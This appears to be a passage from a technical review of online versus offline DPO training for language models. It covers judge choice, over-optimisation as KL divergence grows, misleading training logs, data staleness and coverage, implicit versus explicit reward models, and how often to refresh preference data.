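On TL;DR, online DPO's results depended heavily on the judge. It won 82% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L was the judge, 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, although the responses were equally fresh in all three runs. Human raters gave the policy judged by PaLM 2-XS an average of 3.41, slightly below offline DPO's 3.46. On Helpfulness, however, a PaLM 2-S policy judged by the weaker PaLM 2-XS won 59% of comparisons with offline DPO. Better labels probably don't explain that win, though Gemini Pro's preferences may be closer to PaLM 2-XS's than to those of the human labellers.

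In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared offline and online DPO using feedback that originally came from human labels in both cases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's data. Offline DPO used the human labels directly, while online DPO used a reward model trained on human preferences to judge fresh responses. With GPT-5.2 as the evaluator, the offline policy beat the starting model 84.3% of the time and the online policy 81.7%. After training on UltraFeedback, the two were level at about 69%. A separate reward model scored the online policy higher on Anthropic's data, but the online runs varied widely. These results suggest that much of the gain in the PaLM experiments came from PaLM 2-L's live judgements.

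Length explains part of the gain too. Online DPO produced much longer responses, which both people and language models often prefer. Guo and colleagues sorted the TL;DR responses into six groups by length and found that online DPO's responses scored higher than other policies' responses of the same length. On Helpfulness, they also prompted the judge to prefer short answers. The average response shrank from about 120 tokens to 90, and its score fell from 4.08 to 3.72, still above offline DPO's 3.44. Prompting the judge to prefer very short answers cut responses to about 40 tokens and the score to 3.26. Length can't account for the whole advantage, but this analysis doesn't separate the effect of fresher responses from that of a different judge.

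### How win rate rises and falls

In a 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues measured how quality changes as the policy moves away from the reference. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass through 92,000 TL;DR pairs, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

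For all three methods, win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. A formula from earlier work on reward models in RLHF fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

Here $R$ is quality, with win rate as a proxy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. $R$ peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where its derivative is zero. If $R$ measures the gain over the starting model, the gain disappears at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 ($e^2$) times its value at the peak. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula, so the results don't establish the exact shape.

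At low values of β, most runs with the largest model did best within the first quarter of the pass and then declined. That quarter was 23,000 pairs, or about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Guo and colleagues used the same batch size, peak learning rate and warm-up, but a different model and optimiser, and a β of 0.1. Their offline policy did not decline until step 3,500.

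A lower β let the policy move further from the reference. Small models also moved further and did worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did, and with the largest model its win rate declined little or not at all. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the win rate from falling, so longer responses did not fully explain the decline.

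### Why a low β brings the decline forward

A pair keeps changing the policy for longer when β is low. If training has opened a gap of 46 between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, the margin at β = 0.1 is 4.6. The σ(−margin) factor in the pair's gradient has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the pair has almost no further effect. At β = 0.01, the same gap gives a margin of 0.46 and a factor of 0.39.

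The restraint built into the DPO loss also weakens as the policy moves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show this by expanding the loss around the start of training. If ρ is the gap between the two log-ratios, then for small gaps

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

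The middle term favours a wider gap, and the last, squared term limits it. If the current policy generated both responses, the gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of a KL penalty, so reducing the squared term also pulls the policy back towards the reference. If the reference policy generated them, the directions match only approximately, and only while the two policies are still close.

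Nguyen and colleagues checked this with a reference policy that gives four responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. When β is high, the best policy stays close to the reference and the two gradients point in similar directions. As β falls, the best policy moves away from the reference and the gradients diverge. At very low β they can point in opposing directions, so the squared term no longer keeps the policy close to the reference.

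### Measurements on newer models

The same rise and fall appears in later models. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for two passes. At β = 0.01, DPO did best after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined as KL divergence grew. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the policy's summaries, so a difference in preferences between labeller and judge can't explain the decline. Such a difference could have explained the decline in the 2024 curves, where language models judged policies trained on human labels.

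Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, also used one model both to label the pairs and to evaluate the results. For Pythia-2.8B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of ranked chatbot replies, they calculated the win rate DPO should reach at each β if training found the ideal policy. DPO came close to this at higher values of β but fell short at lower ones, where a larger improvement should have been possible.

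More training data can also make the result worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO did worse after training on a full dataset than after 100,000 samples. It suggests overfitting to the training prompts as a possible cause but does not test this. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes curves that rise and then fall as common among methods of this kind.

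On Anthropic's data, He and colleagues found that win rate again peaked and then fell as KL divergence increased. But in a run with tuned settings, DPO's win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. That 0.3-point drop is not a measurable loss of quality, because a test on 1,000 responses has an error of about 1.1 points. The tuned run may still have missed some gains. Ultra-DPO, which uses the same human labels but also trains on the policy's own samples, reached 87.8%.

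So the decline persisted in newer models, but its size depends heavily on tuning. These curves come from models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The decline may be milder in much bigger models, since larger Pythia models were less prone to it.

### What training logs show and miss

A DPO log usually tracks the loss, the reward margin and the reward accuracy. When the policy overfits, the training loss keeps falling, the margin keeps growing and the accuracy approaches 100%. These all look like improvements because none of the metrics is measured on responses the policy has just written. A flat or falling win rate at the same time is the warning sign. Rafailov and colleagues found that the loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did. Accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC, and the correlation for IPO was weak and arose only because larger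 models did better on both measures.

Held-out pairs can miss the problem if they have the same source as the training pairs. Take the earlier example with three responses, and suppose that judges always prefer A to B and B to C. Both the training and the held-out pairs compare only A with B, and β is 0.1:

| | A | B | C | Loss on held-out pairs | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
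| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 69% |
| Later checkpoint | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.521 | 42% |

The win rate counts identical responses as half a win. The later checkpoint separates A from B more clearly, so its held-out loss is lower, but it writes C more than half the time and loses to the reference model. Zhang and Ranganath use the same kind of shift to show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. They add that this can happen even when the pairs come from the starting model.

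The experiments by He and colleagues show the same split in a real model. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons kept improving after the win rate had peaked. At five points in training, the researchers also sampled two responses from the policy to each of 1,000 prompts and checked whether the implicit reward ranked them in the same order as GPT-5.2 did. Agreement fell from 60.3% a fifth of the way through a pass to 54.6% at the end, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These figures come from tests of Ultra-DPO, so those for ordinary DPO may differ.

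Held-out loss can also give a false alarm. In the training curves in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), higher held-out loss went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss would have picked a worse checkpoint. One reason this can happen is that the loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a policy ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of the same size $m$ on every pair. Its loss is

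$$0.7\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{m})$$

The DPO loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the implicit reward margin $m$ is 0.85. At $m = 3$ the loss is 0.949, which is worse than before training, even though the policy still ranks the same 70% of pairs correctly. The responses the policy generates could have improved as the margin grew from 0.85 to 3.

The implicit reward of the chosen response may be a better guide in some tasks. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that carry out customer-service tasks. One configuration overfitted so badly that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Across the configurations, a positive chosen reward was a better sign of a good checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy.

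This rule doesn't carry over to summarisation. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rate at first improved as the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only after they had lost a lot. The tasks probably differ because a post has many good summaries, so probability can move from one to another, while a tool call often has only one correct form.

Training logs can also look normal while the model's outputs are poor for reasons unrelated to the data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The developers used a fixed dataset of Qwen3 responses released with *Olmo 3* (2025). DPO converged, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than it had before DPO. The same recipe did not harm a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The developers suspected that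 the problem came from the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks, which they had configured for much higher learning rates. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning.

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. This requires a judge, but far fewer judgements than online training. Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts for each checkpoint, as many as two steps of online DPO would use at their batch size. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

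## Is staleness the cause, or the data's coverage, its quality or the loss?

Guo and colleagues' online policies were trained on fresher responses than their offline policies, but also with a different judge and far more judgements. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave both kinds of training the same preference data and loss, and online training still produced better policies. When they replayed an online run's data in random order, most of the advantage disappeared, which points to staleness. Alternatively, online training may do better because it uses a separate reward model, which may judge unfamiliar responses better than DPO's implicit reward does.

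### One set of judgements, used in two ways

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: TL;DR, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, which takes two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. They then relabelled every pair with the golden model and used its labels as the ground truth.

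In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, the same pairs were first used to train a "proxy" preference model of the same size. The policy then learned from its own fresh responses, labelled by the proxy. The golden model never labelled these responses, so online training used no preference information that offline training lacked. If anything, the offline policy had better labels, because they came directly from the golden model.

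Both kinds of run used the IPO loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_w - h_l - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2\Big]$$

At β = 0.1, their usual setting, this pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards 5. They expect similar results for DPO.

Each policy's score was its win rate against a fixed, very strong policy, as judged by the golden model. Tang and colleagues plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model to compare policies that had moved equally far from it. They tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths offline, but used a single configuration from earlier work online.

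On all four datasets, win rate rose and then fell for both methods. The online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference in peaks was larger on TL;DR and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

### The same responses in a different order

An online policy might do better simply because it sees more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 (4,000 steps of 32 pairs). Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again.

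The shuffled data contained the same prompts, responses and labels, but training on it did little better than training on the original offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap, and neither can the number of judgements or the proxy's labels. The runs differed in when the policy was trained on each pair. After shuffling, a policy at step 100 may be trained on two responses from step 3,900 that it would almost never generate itself. At step 3,900, it may be trained on an outdated pair from step 100.

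The feedback didn't have to be perfectly fresh. The results stayed about the same with light shuffling, which kept most pairs near their original position, and became clearly worse only with more thorough shuffling.

However, shuffling also removes the gradual improvement in response quality. The weakest responses come first in an online run, but shuffling moves some of them to the end, where they might undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore tested whether better responses would help, using the final online policy to generate both responses in every pair and the golden model to label them. Policies trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model and stayed far below the policy that generated the data.

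This result conflicts with the theory behind IPO, which Tang and colleagues interpret as predicting an improvement over whichever policy generated the data. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes that this policy gives some probability to every response. A highly trained policy generates a narrow range of responses, so its pairs contain little evidence about what the SFT model generates.

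Two more datasets helped to separate closeness to the SFT model from the contrast between the responses:

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, which resembles the SFT model's output | Hard to beat |
| SFT model and online policy at step 800 | About as good, depending on the task |
| Online policy at step 800 and at step 4,000 | Worse, despite the contrast between the responses |
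| Online policy at step 4,000, both responses | Barely better than the SFT model |

Pairs were useful when at least one response came from the SFT model. They gave the policy a good first update, much like the first update of an online run. These experiments rule out low-quality responses as the main problem, but they don't test whether a fixed dataset would work better if its responses improved gradually.

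The original dataset did well partly because Tang and colleagues had trained the SFT model on both responses from every pair in all four datasets, so it already wrote text similar to the dataset's. The initial shift between the data and the model was therefore small, and the gap they measured comes mostly from the gradual shift during training. A developer who trains on responses downloaded from unrelated models would add an initial shift that this experiment leaves out.

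### Good classifiers can be worse writers

DPO and IPO train a policy to classify pairs, but Tang and colleagues found that the policies that classified best did not produce the best responses. They measured each policy's reward accuracy against the golden model's labels. On pairs from the original dataset, offline policies reached 60% to 70%. Online policies produced better responses, although their accuracy stayed just under 50%, no better than guessing. Even among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

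As an online policy learns to separate the responses in one batch, the responses it generates change, so the next batch is different. This gradually moves probability towards better responses without teaching the policy to classify old ones. The probability of chosen responses fell in all the runs, but it fell most offline, where a policy can become more accurate just by lowering the probability of rejected responses more than that of chosen ones.

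Tang and colleagues also sampled pairs of responses from each policy and found that the policy's log-ratios predicted which response the golden model preferred no better than chance, even for online policies. If the golden model's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, an ideal policy would rank such pairs correctly, so all of these policies were probably far from the theoretical optimum.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparing either probability with the reference policy's. This accuracy and the win rate rose together early in training, but moved in opposite directions once the policy had moved far from the reference. Pooling checkpoints from different stages could therefore hide a real relationship between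 them.

By this stricter measure, most of the models tested scored below 60%. Zephyr's DPO model scored 42% on one dataset, where perfect optimisation would typically give 99%. The reference policy is part of the reason. If it makes the rejected response $e^{10}$ times as probable as the chosen one, then at β = 0.1 the policy needs a reward margin of 1 just to make the two equally probable. By then the loss has already fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. DPO can therefore reduce its loss substantially while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

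### A different loss and larger policies

Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with a loss they call Best-of-2, which trains the policy to imitate the chosen response in each pair and ignores the rejected one. On TL;DR and helpfulness, online training again beat ordinary offline training, so the gap does not depend on contrasting two responses. On Chatbot Arena, the offline policy did as well as the online one and slightly better at high KL divergence.

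But with Best-of-2, the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run, so the order of the pairs no longer mattered and coverage was enough to explain the difference. This may be because imitation makes a good response more likely whether or not the policy currently generates it. IPO only sets the gap between two log-ratios, and on a stale pair the policy can reach that gap without making any good response more likely. The damage from staleness therefore depends partly on the loss.

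The answer may also depend on the size of the policy. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters while keeping the same proxy judge. At each size, they compared the 90th percentile of each method's results with that of the online method. As the policies grew, the shortfall from shuffling shrank considerably on two of the three tasks. The shortfall from ordinary offline data also shrank, but much more slowly. Larger policies seem to lose less performance from badly timed data as long as it covers the right responses. The trend rests on only three sizes, though, and the larger policies were trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

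### Where the best responses lie

The gap on Chatbot Arena was small throughout, so fresh responses must matter more for some tasks than for others. According to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), how much they matter depends on how often the reference policy already produces the best responses. A fixed dataset may be enough if it produces them often, but if it rarely does, the trained policy has to move far from the reference policy, and fresh samples help it do so.

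Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses is very good. A fixed set of 10,000 pairs from this policy contains about 20 such responses. If training raises their share to one in ten, the next 10,000 fresh pairs contain about 2,000. But if half of the reference policy's responses were very good, the original dataset would contain about 10,000 of them and fresh samples would add little.

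Tajwar and colleagues first tested this in a small artificial problem, where a response was a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The reference policy rarely produced the highest-scoring tokens in one version of the problem and often produced them in another. With the total number of samples fixed, the policy learned more when it generated them in small, frequent batches than in large ones, whose later samples were stale by the time the policy trained on them. Large batches hurt learning much more when the best tokens were rare.

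They then trained language models to write responses of a particular length, which let them measure true quality exactly:

| Task | How often does the SFT model write the best responses? | What did the preference data contain? | Effect of staler samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for the average length | Often | Typical responses | Little or none |
| Be as short as possible | Rarely | Typical responses | Slower learning and worse results |
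| Be as short as possible, skewed data | Rarely | 95% shortened responses | Worse results, with a larger gap |

As in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the judge was a reward model trained on the original preference data, so the fresh samples added no new information about preferences. PPO's samples were never more than three updates out of date, because even with the largest batches it made only four updates before generating again. Online DPO learned faster than offline DPO and ended up with a better policy when the best responses were rare, but it did no better when they were common.

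Reusing fresh samples did less harm. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, probably because it limits the influence of samples whose probability under the current policy has changed a lot. A method that imitates the best of several responses improved when it used each sample twice but got worse with heavy reuse.

The theoretical paper *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, under Bradley–Terry preferences and a log-linear policy, each round of on-policy DPO improves coverage around the best policy if the batch is large enough. This makes the next batch more informative, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. No method that uses only samples from the starting policy can match this rate. Coverage and freshness are therefore not entirely separate explanations, because fresh sampling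 is a way to improve coverage where it is useful for training the policy. The shuffling experiment shows that having this coverage somewhere in the dataset may not be enough.

The SFT model may already write good responses fairly often on Chatbot Arena. Nobody has measured this, but it would also explain why simply imitating the chosen responses worked well there. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) instead proposes that on-policy data mainly helps with tasks that have objectively correct answers, such as maths, and cites the small gap on Chatbot Arena as support. This fits the rest of Tang and colleagues' results less well, because the gap was larger on summarisation and helpfulness, which also lack a single correct answer.

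### Does online training just have a better judge?

Online training usually relies on an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an added output for the score. If this model is more accurate on unfamiliar responses than DPO's implicit reward, online training could perform better because of its reward model rather than its fresh data.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy judge was more accurate than the policies. It correctly classified about 70% to 90% of its training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. It was also more accurate on the responses that the online policy wrote, although its accuracy fell as that policy changed. The weak relation between a policy's own accuracy and its win rate doesn't rule this explanation out, because an online policy depends on its judge's accuracy.

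Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained three open models with about 2 or 7 billion parameters on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and from five others. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly for some of these combinations:

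| Model and training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Anthropic | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-7B, Chatbot Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B, UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Anthropic | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |

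On pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward did better than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons, so the two were about equal. On pairs from other datasets, it did better in over 90% of comparisons, by an average of about 3 percentage points. There were exceptions, such as Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, which ranked UltraFeedback pairs slightly better with the implicit reward.

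A difference of 3 points can have a larger effect on the trained policy. Lin and colleagues took Gemma-2B after ordinary DPO, which had raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 5.88% to 10.09%, and ran two more rounds of DPO with new responses each time. The win rate rose to 13.86% with the explicit reward as judge, but only to 11.13% with the first DPO policy's implicit reward. Fresh responses with the weaker judge gave about a quarter of the improvement (1.04 points instead of 3.77). This result comes from one small model and doesn't isolate freshness, since the later rounds also used new prompts.

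Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the poorer generalisation of DPO's implicit reward model to its reliance on exact wording. In a simplified case, every response is a single word, and training changes only the vectors with which the model scores words. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected words' scores, so a training step changes only those two words' vectors. Two words absent from the training data keep the same relative reward, and the model's accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model instead applies a single set of weights to its internal representation of the whole response. If two responses have similar meanings and similar representations, learning to reward one also raises the reward of the other.

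One experiment tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, labelled as chosen, and four that expressed disagreement, labelled as rejected. After training, the explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training must have pushed the implicit reward for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

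After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the test responses. They were as accurate or better on maths and code, so the weakness does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar data. Reliance on wording can also lead DPO to learn spurious features, because a model's characteristic patterns often consist of particular words.

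A better judge can't be the whole explanation, however. In the shuffling experiment, the proxy labelled all the pairs for both runs, yet the shuffled run did much worse than the online run. Fresh responses seem to help most when the judge labels them accurately.

### Judging a response and writing one

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, question whether fresh samples have any value of their own. A reward model trained on the original pairs contains no information about preferences beyond what is in those pairs, so labelling new responses with it adds none. In principle, one could even compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the policy. They prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training finds the optimum.

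The experiments still showed a gap between online and offline DPO. They used Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation dataset. A separate reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as offline DPO and trained on the same preference pairs. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings. Online training did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the dataset.

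Swamy and colleagues attribute this to judging being easier than generating. A simple reward model may be enough to recognise a good summary even though writing one is complicated, just as checking a solved Sudoku is easier than solving one. Online training first finds a simple reward model and then looks for a policy that scores well under it. Offline DPO has to search through all policies, including many that no simple reward would favour, so the same data narrows the choice less.

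If this is right, the gap between online and offline training should vanish when judging is as hard as generating. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 point. In the second, summaries were scored by how many words they shared, in the same order, with a human-written reference, and online training gave no improvement. A judge would need to know the reference to apply this score, and a model that knew the reference could copy it.

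Both results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset covers more of the good ones and the policy has less room to drift away from the data. When the score is based on words shared with a reference summary, a reward model has to estimate it for a new post without the reference. Fresh responses would then help little simply because the reward model scored them inaccurately.

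Swamy and colleagues generated all the online responses for a round before training on them, so these responses went stale during the round, as offline data does. When the SFT model generated them, the advantage over ordinary DPO can't have come from reducing the gradual shift. It could have come from a smaller initial shift, since the original dataset contained human comparisons of summaries from many different models. A further experiment fits this explanation. When the SFT model also generated the offline pairs and GPT-4o judged them, the online advantage largely disappeared. It returned when the policy already trained with DPO generated a new set. But GPT-4o also evaluated the final policies, so its offline labels may have suited that test better than the human labels did.

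The argument about information also doesn't settle whether timing matters, because we can't predict from a theorem about the optimum which policy a few thousand training steps will reach. Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset contained exactly the same information as the original run, but only one of the two orders produced a good policy.

Razin and colleagues also dispute one version of the argument about judging and generating. If DPO's implicit reward were a poor judge because the policy must also learn to generate good responses, a policy that can't generate them should judge badly. They prove that this needn't be so. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses satisfies

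$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If correct responses start with a total probability of one in a trillion, the policy can rank responses perfectly and still produce a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts.

In their experiment, a model had to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward (98.0%), but the policy never generated a correct one. Having to generate responses as well as judge them therefore doesn't explain why DPO's implicit reward judges unfamiliar wording badly. The experiment does support Swamy and colleagues' broader point that a policy can learn from fixed pairs to judge responses without learning to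 write good ones.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that no single method is always best in theory. If the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions, but not the true one, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO. Under other limitations, RLHF or offline DPO can perform better. The paper also gives an example where the true reward depends on only a few features and RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to learn it. A separate reward model can therefore have an advantage even if staleness does no harm.

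### How much of the gap is staleness?

None of these studies reports what percentage of the gap is due to the timing of the data. For IPO with small policies on summarisation and helpfulness, timing seems to account for most of the gap that Tang and colleagues found, because shuffling left everything else in the dataset unchanged. Timing accounts for much less of the gap on Chatbot Arena, and for almost none of it with the Best-of-2 loss. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, the reward model and the initial shift may matter as much as timing or more.

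These proportions may differ for current models, because the largest policy in the experiments had 11 billion parameters and the effect of shuffling was already shrinking at that size. A much larger policy might learn well from shuffled data, but it would still need data that covers the right responses, which an ordinary offline dataset may not provide.

The synthetic judges could also inflate the benefit of online training. Tang and colleagues trained their proxy on consistent labels from a single model in the same family. People disagree, so a proxy trained on their labels would probably be less accurate, which would make fresh responses less useful. He and colleagues used human labels and found little difference in win rate between online and offline DPO. Repeating the shuffling experiment with human labels and a larger policy would show whether timing still matters.

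## How fresh must the data be, and what does freshness leave unfixed?

Collecting new pairs at every step requires many judgments. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in their online policy only after about 2,000 steps, which took about 256,000 judged samples. A language model can judge that many, but human labellers rarely can. Refreshing the data much less often seems to keep most of the benefit, at least when a model or an automatic checker does the judging.

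### From one dataset to new pairs at every step

Between fully offline and fully online training lies iterative DPO. The developer trains on one set of pairs, uses the resulting policy to write the next set, and repeats this for a few rounds. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the whole range as one procedure with an adjustable interval, $s$:

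1. Copy the current policy's weights into a separate generating model.
2. Have the generating model write several responses to each prompt for the next $s$ training steps.
3. Have the judge score the responses, and make one pair per prompt.
4. Take $s$ DPO steps on these pairs, then go back to step 1.

With $s = 1$, this is online DPO. With $s = \infty$, training never returns to step 1, so the procedure is offline DPO on the starting model's own responses. Lanchantin and colleagues call the settings in between semi-online, where the policy trains on responses at most $s-1$ updates old. A larger $s$ saves time because the generating model can answer all the prompts for an interval in parallel. The developer can either update the reference policy in step 1 or leave it fixed.

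### Refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 steps

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. The first was maths problems from the NuminaMath collection, where a program checked each final answer against a known one. Each preference pair used a random correct response as the chosen one and a random incorrect response as the rejected one. They skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

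The second task was open-ended chat, with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Chat responses can't be checked against a correct answer, so a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed the pair. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses and favours those that score above the group's average.

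The maths results are percentages of correct answers on three tests:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

For chat, they used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (with a correction for length) and Arena-Hard, and two judges, GPT-4 and GPT-4o:

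| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

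Refreshing the data every 100 steps closed 99% of the gap between offline and online DPO on Math500 and NuminaMath combined, while refreshing every 10 steps closed 79%. More frequent refreshing is unlikely to be worse, so the difference is probably noise. The standard error on Math500 is more than 1 point, even without counting variation between training runs, because it covers only the sampling of answers. Across the four chat scores, refreshing every 10 steps closed 87% of the gap and refreshing every 5 steps closed 90%. But on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, refreshing every 10 steps closed only 39%.

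The offline pairs came from the starting model and the same judge labelled the pairs in every run, so neither an initial shift nor better labels can explain these gaps. In the maths runs, though, the reference policy moved at every refresh, which lets a policy move further from its starting point than offline DPO does. The chat runs all kept the reference fixed, so they are better evidence that freshness matters. Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable with their chat settings, so that interval is not safe everywhere.

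### One extra round of collection

A developer who pays people for labels might manage two rounds of collection. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with a fixed budget of about 10,000 labels per task. They trained Gemma-2B and measured how often its responses beat human-written references. A reward model supplied the labels in place of people. In their method, the reference policy is always the model that wrote the current pairs. With a single round of collection, the method is the same as offline DPO.

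| Training | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO (one round) | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO, two rounds | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| Online DPO, fixed reference | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO, new pairs at every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

Splitting the same budget into two rounds gave 47% of the gain from constant refreshing on TL;DR and 61% on Helpfulness. But each refresh also moved the reference. On TL;DR, fresh pairs added 5.2 points with the reference fixed, and moving the reference as well added another 12.3.

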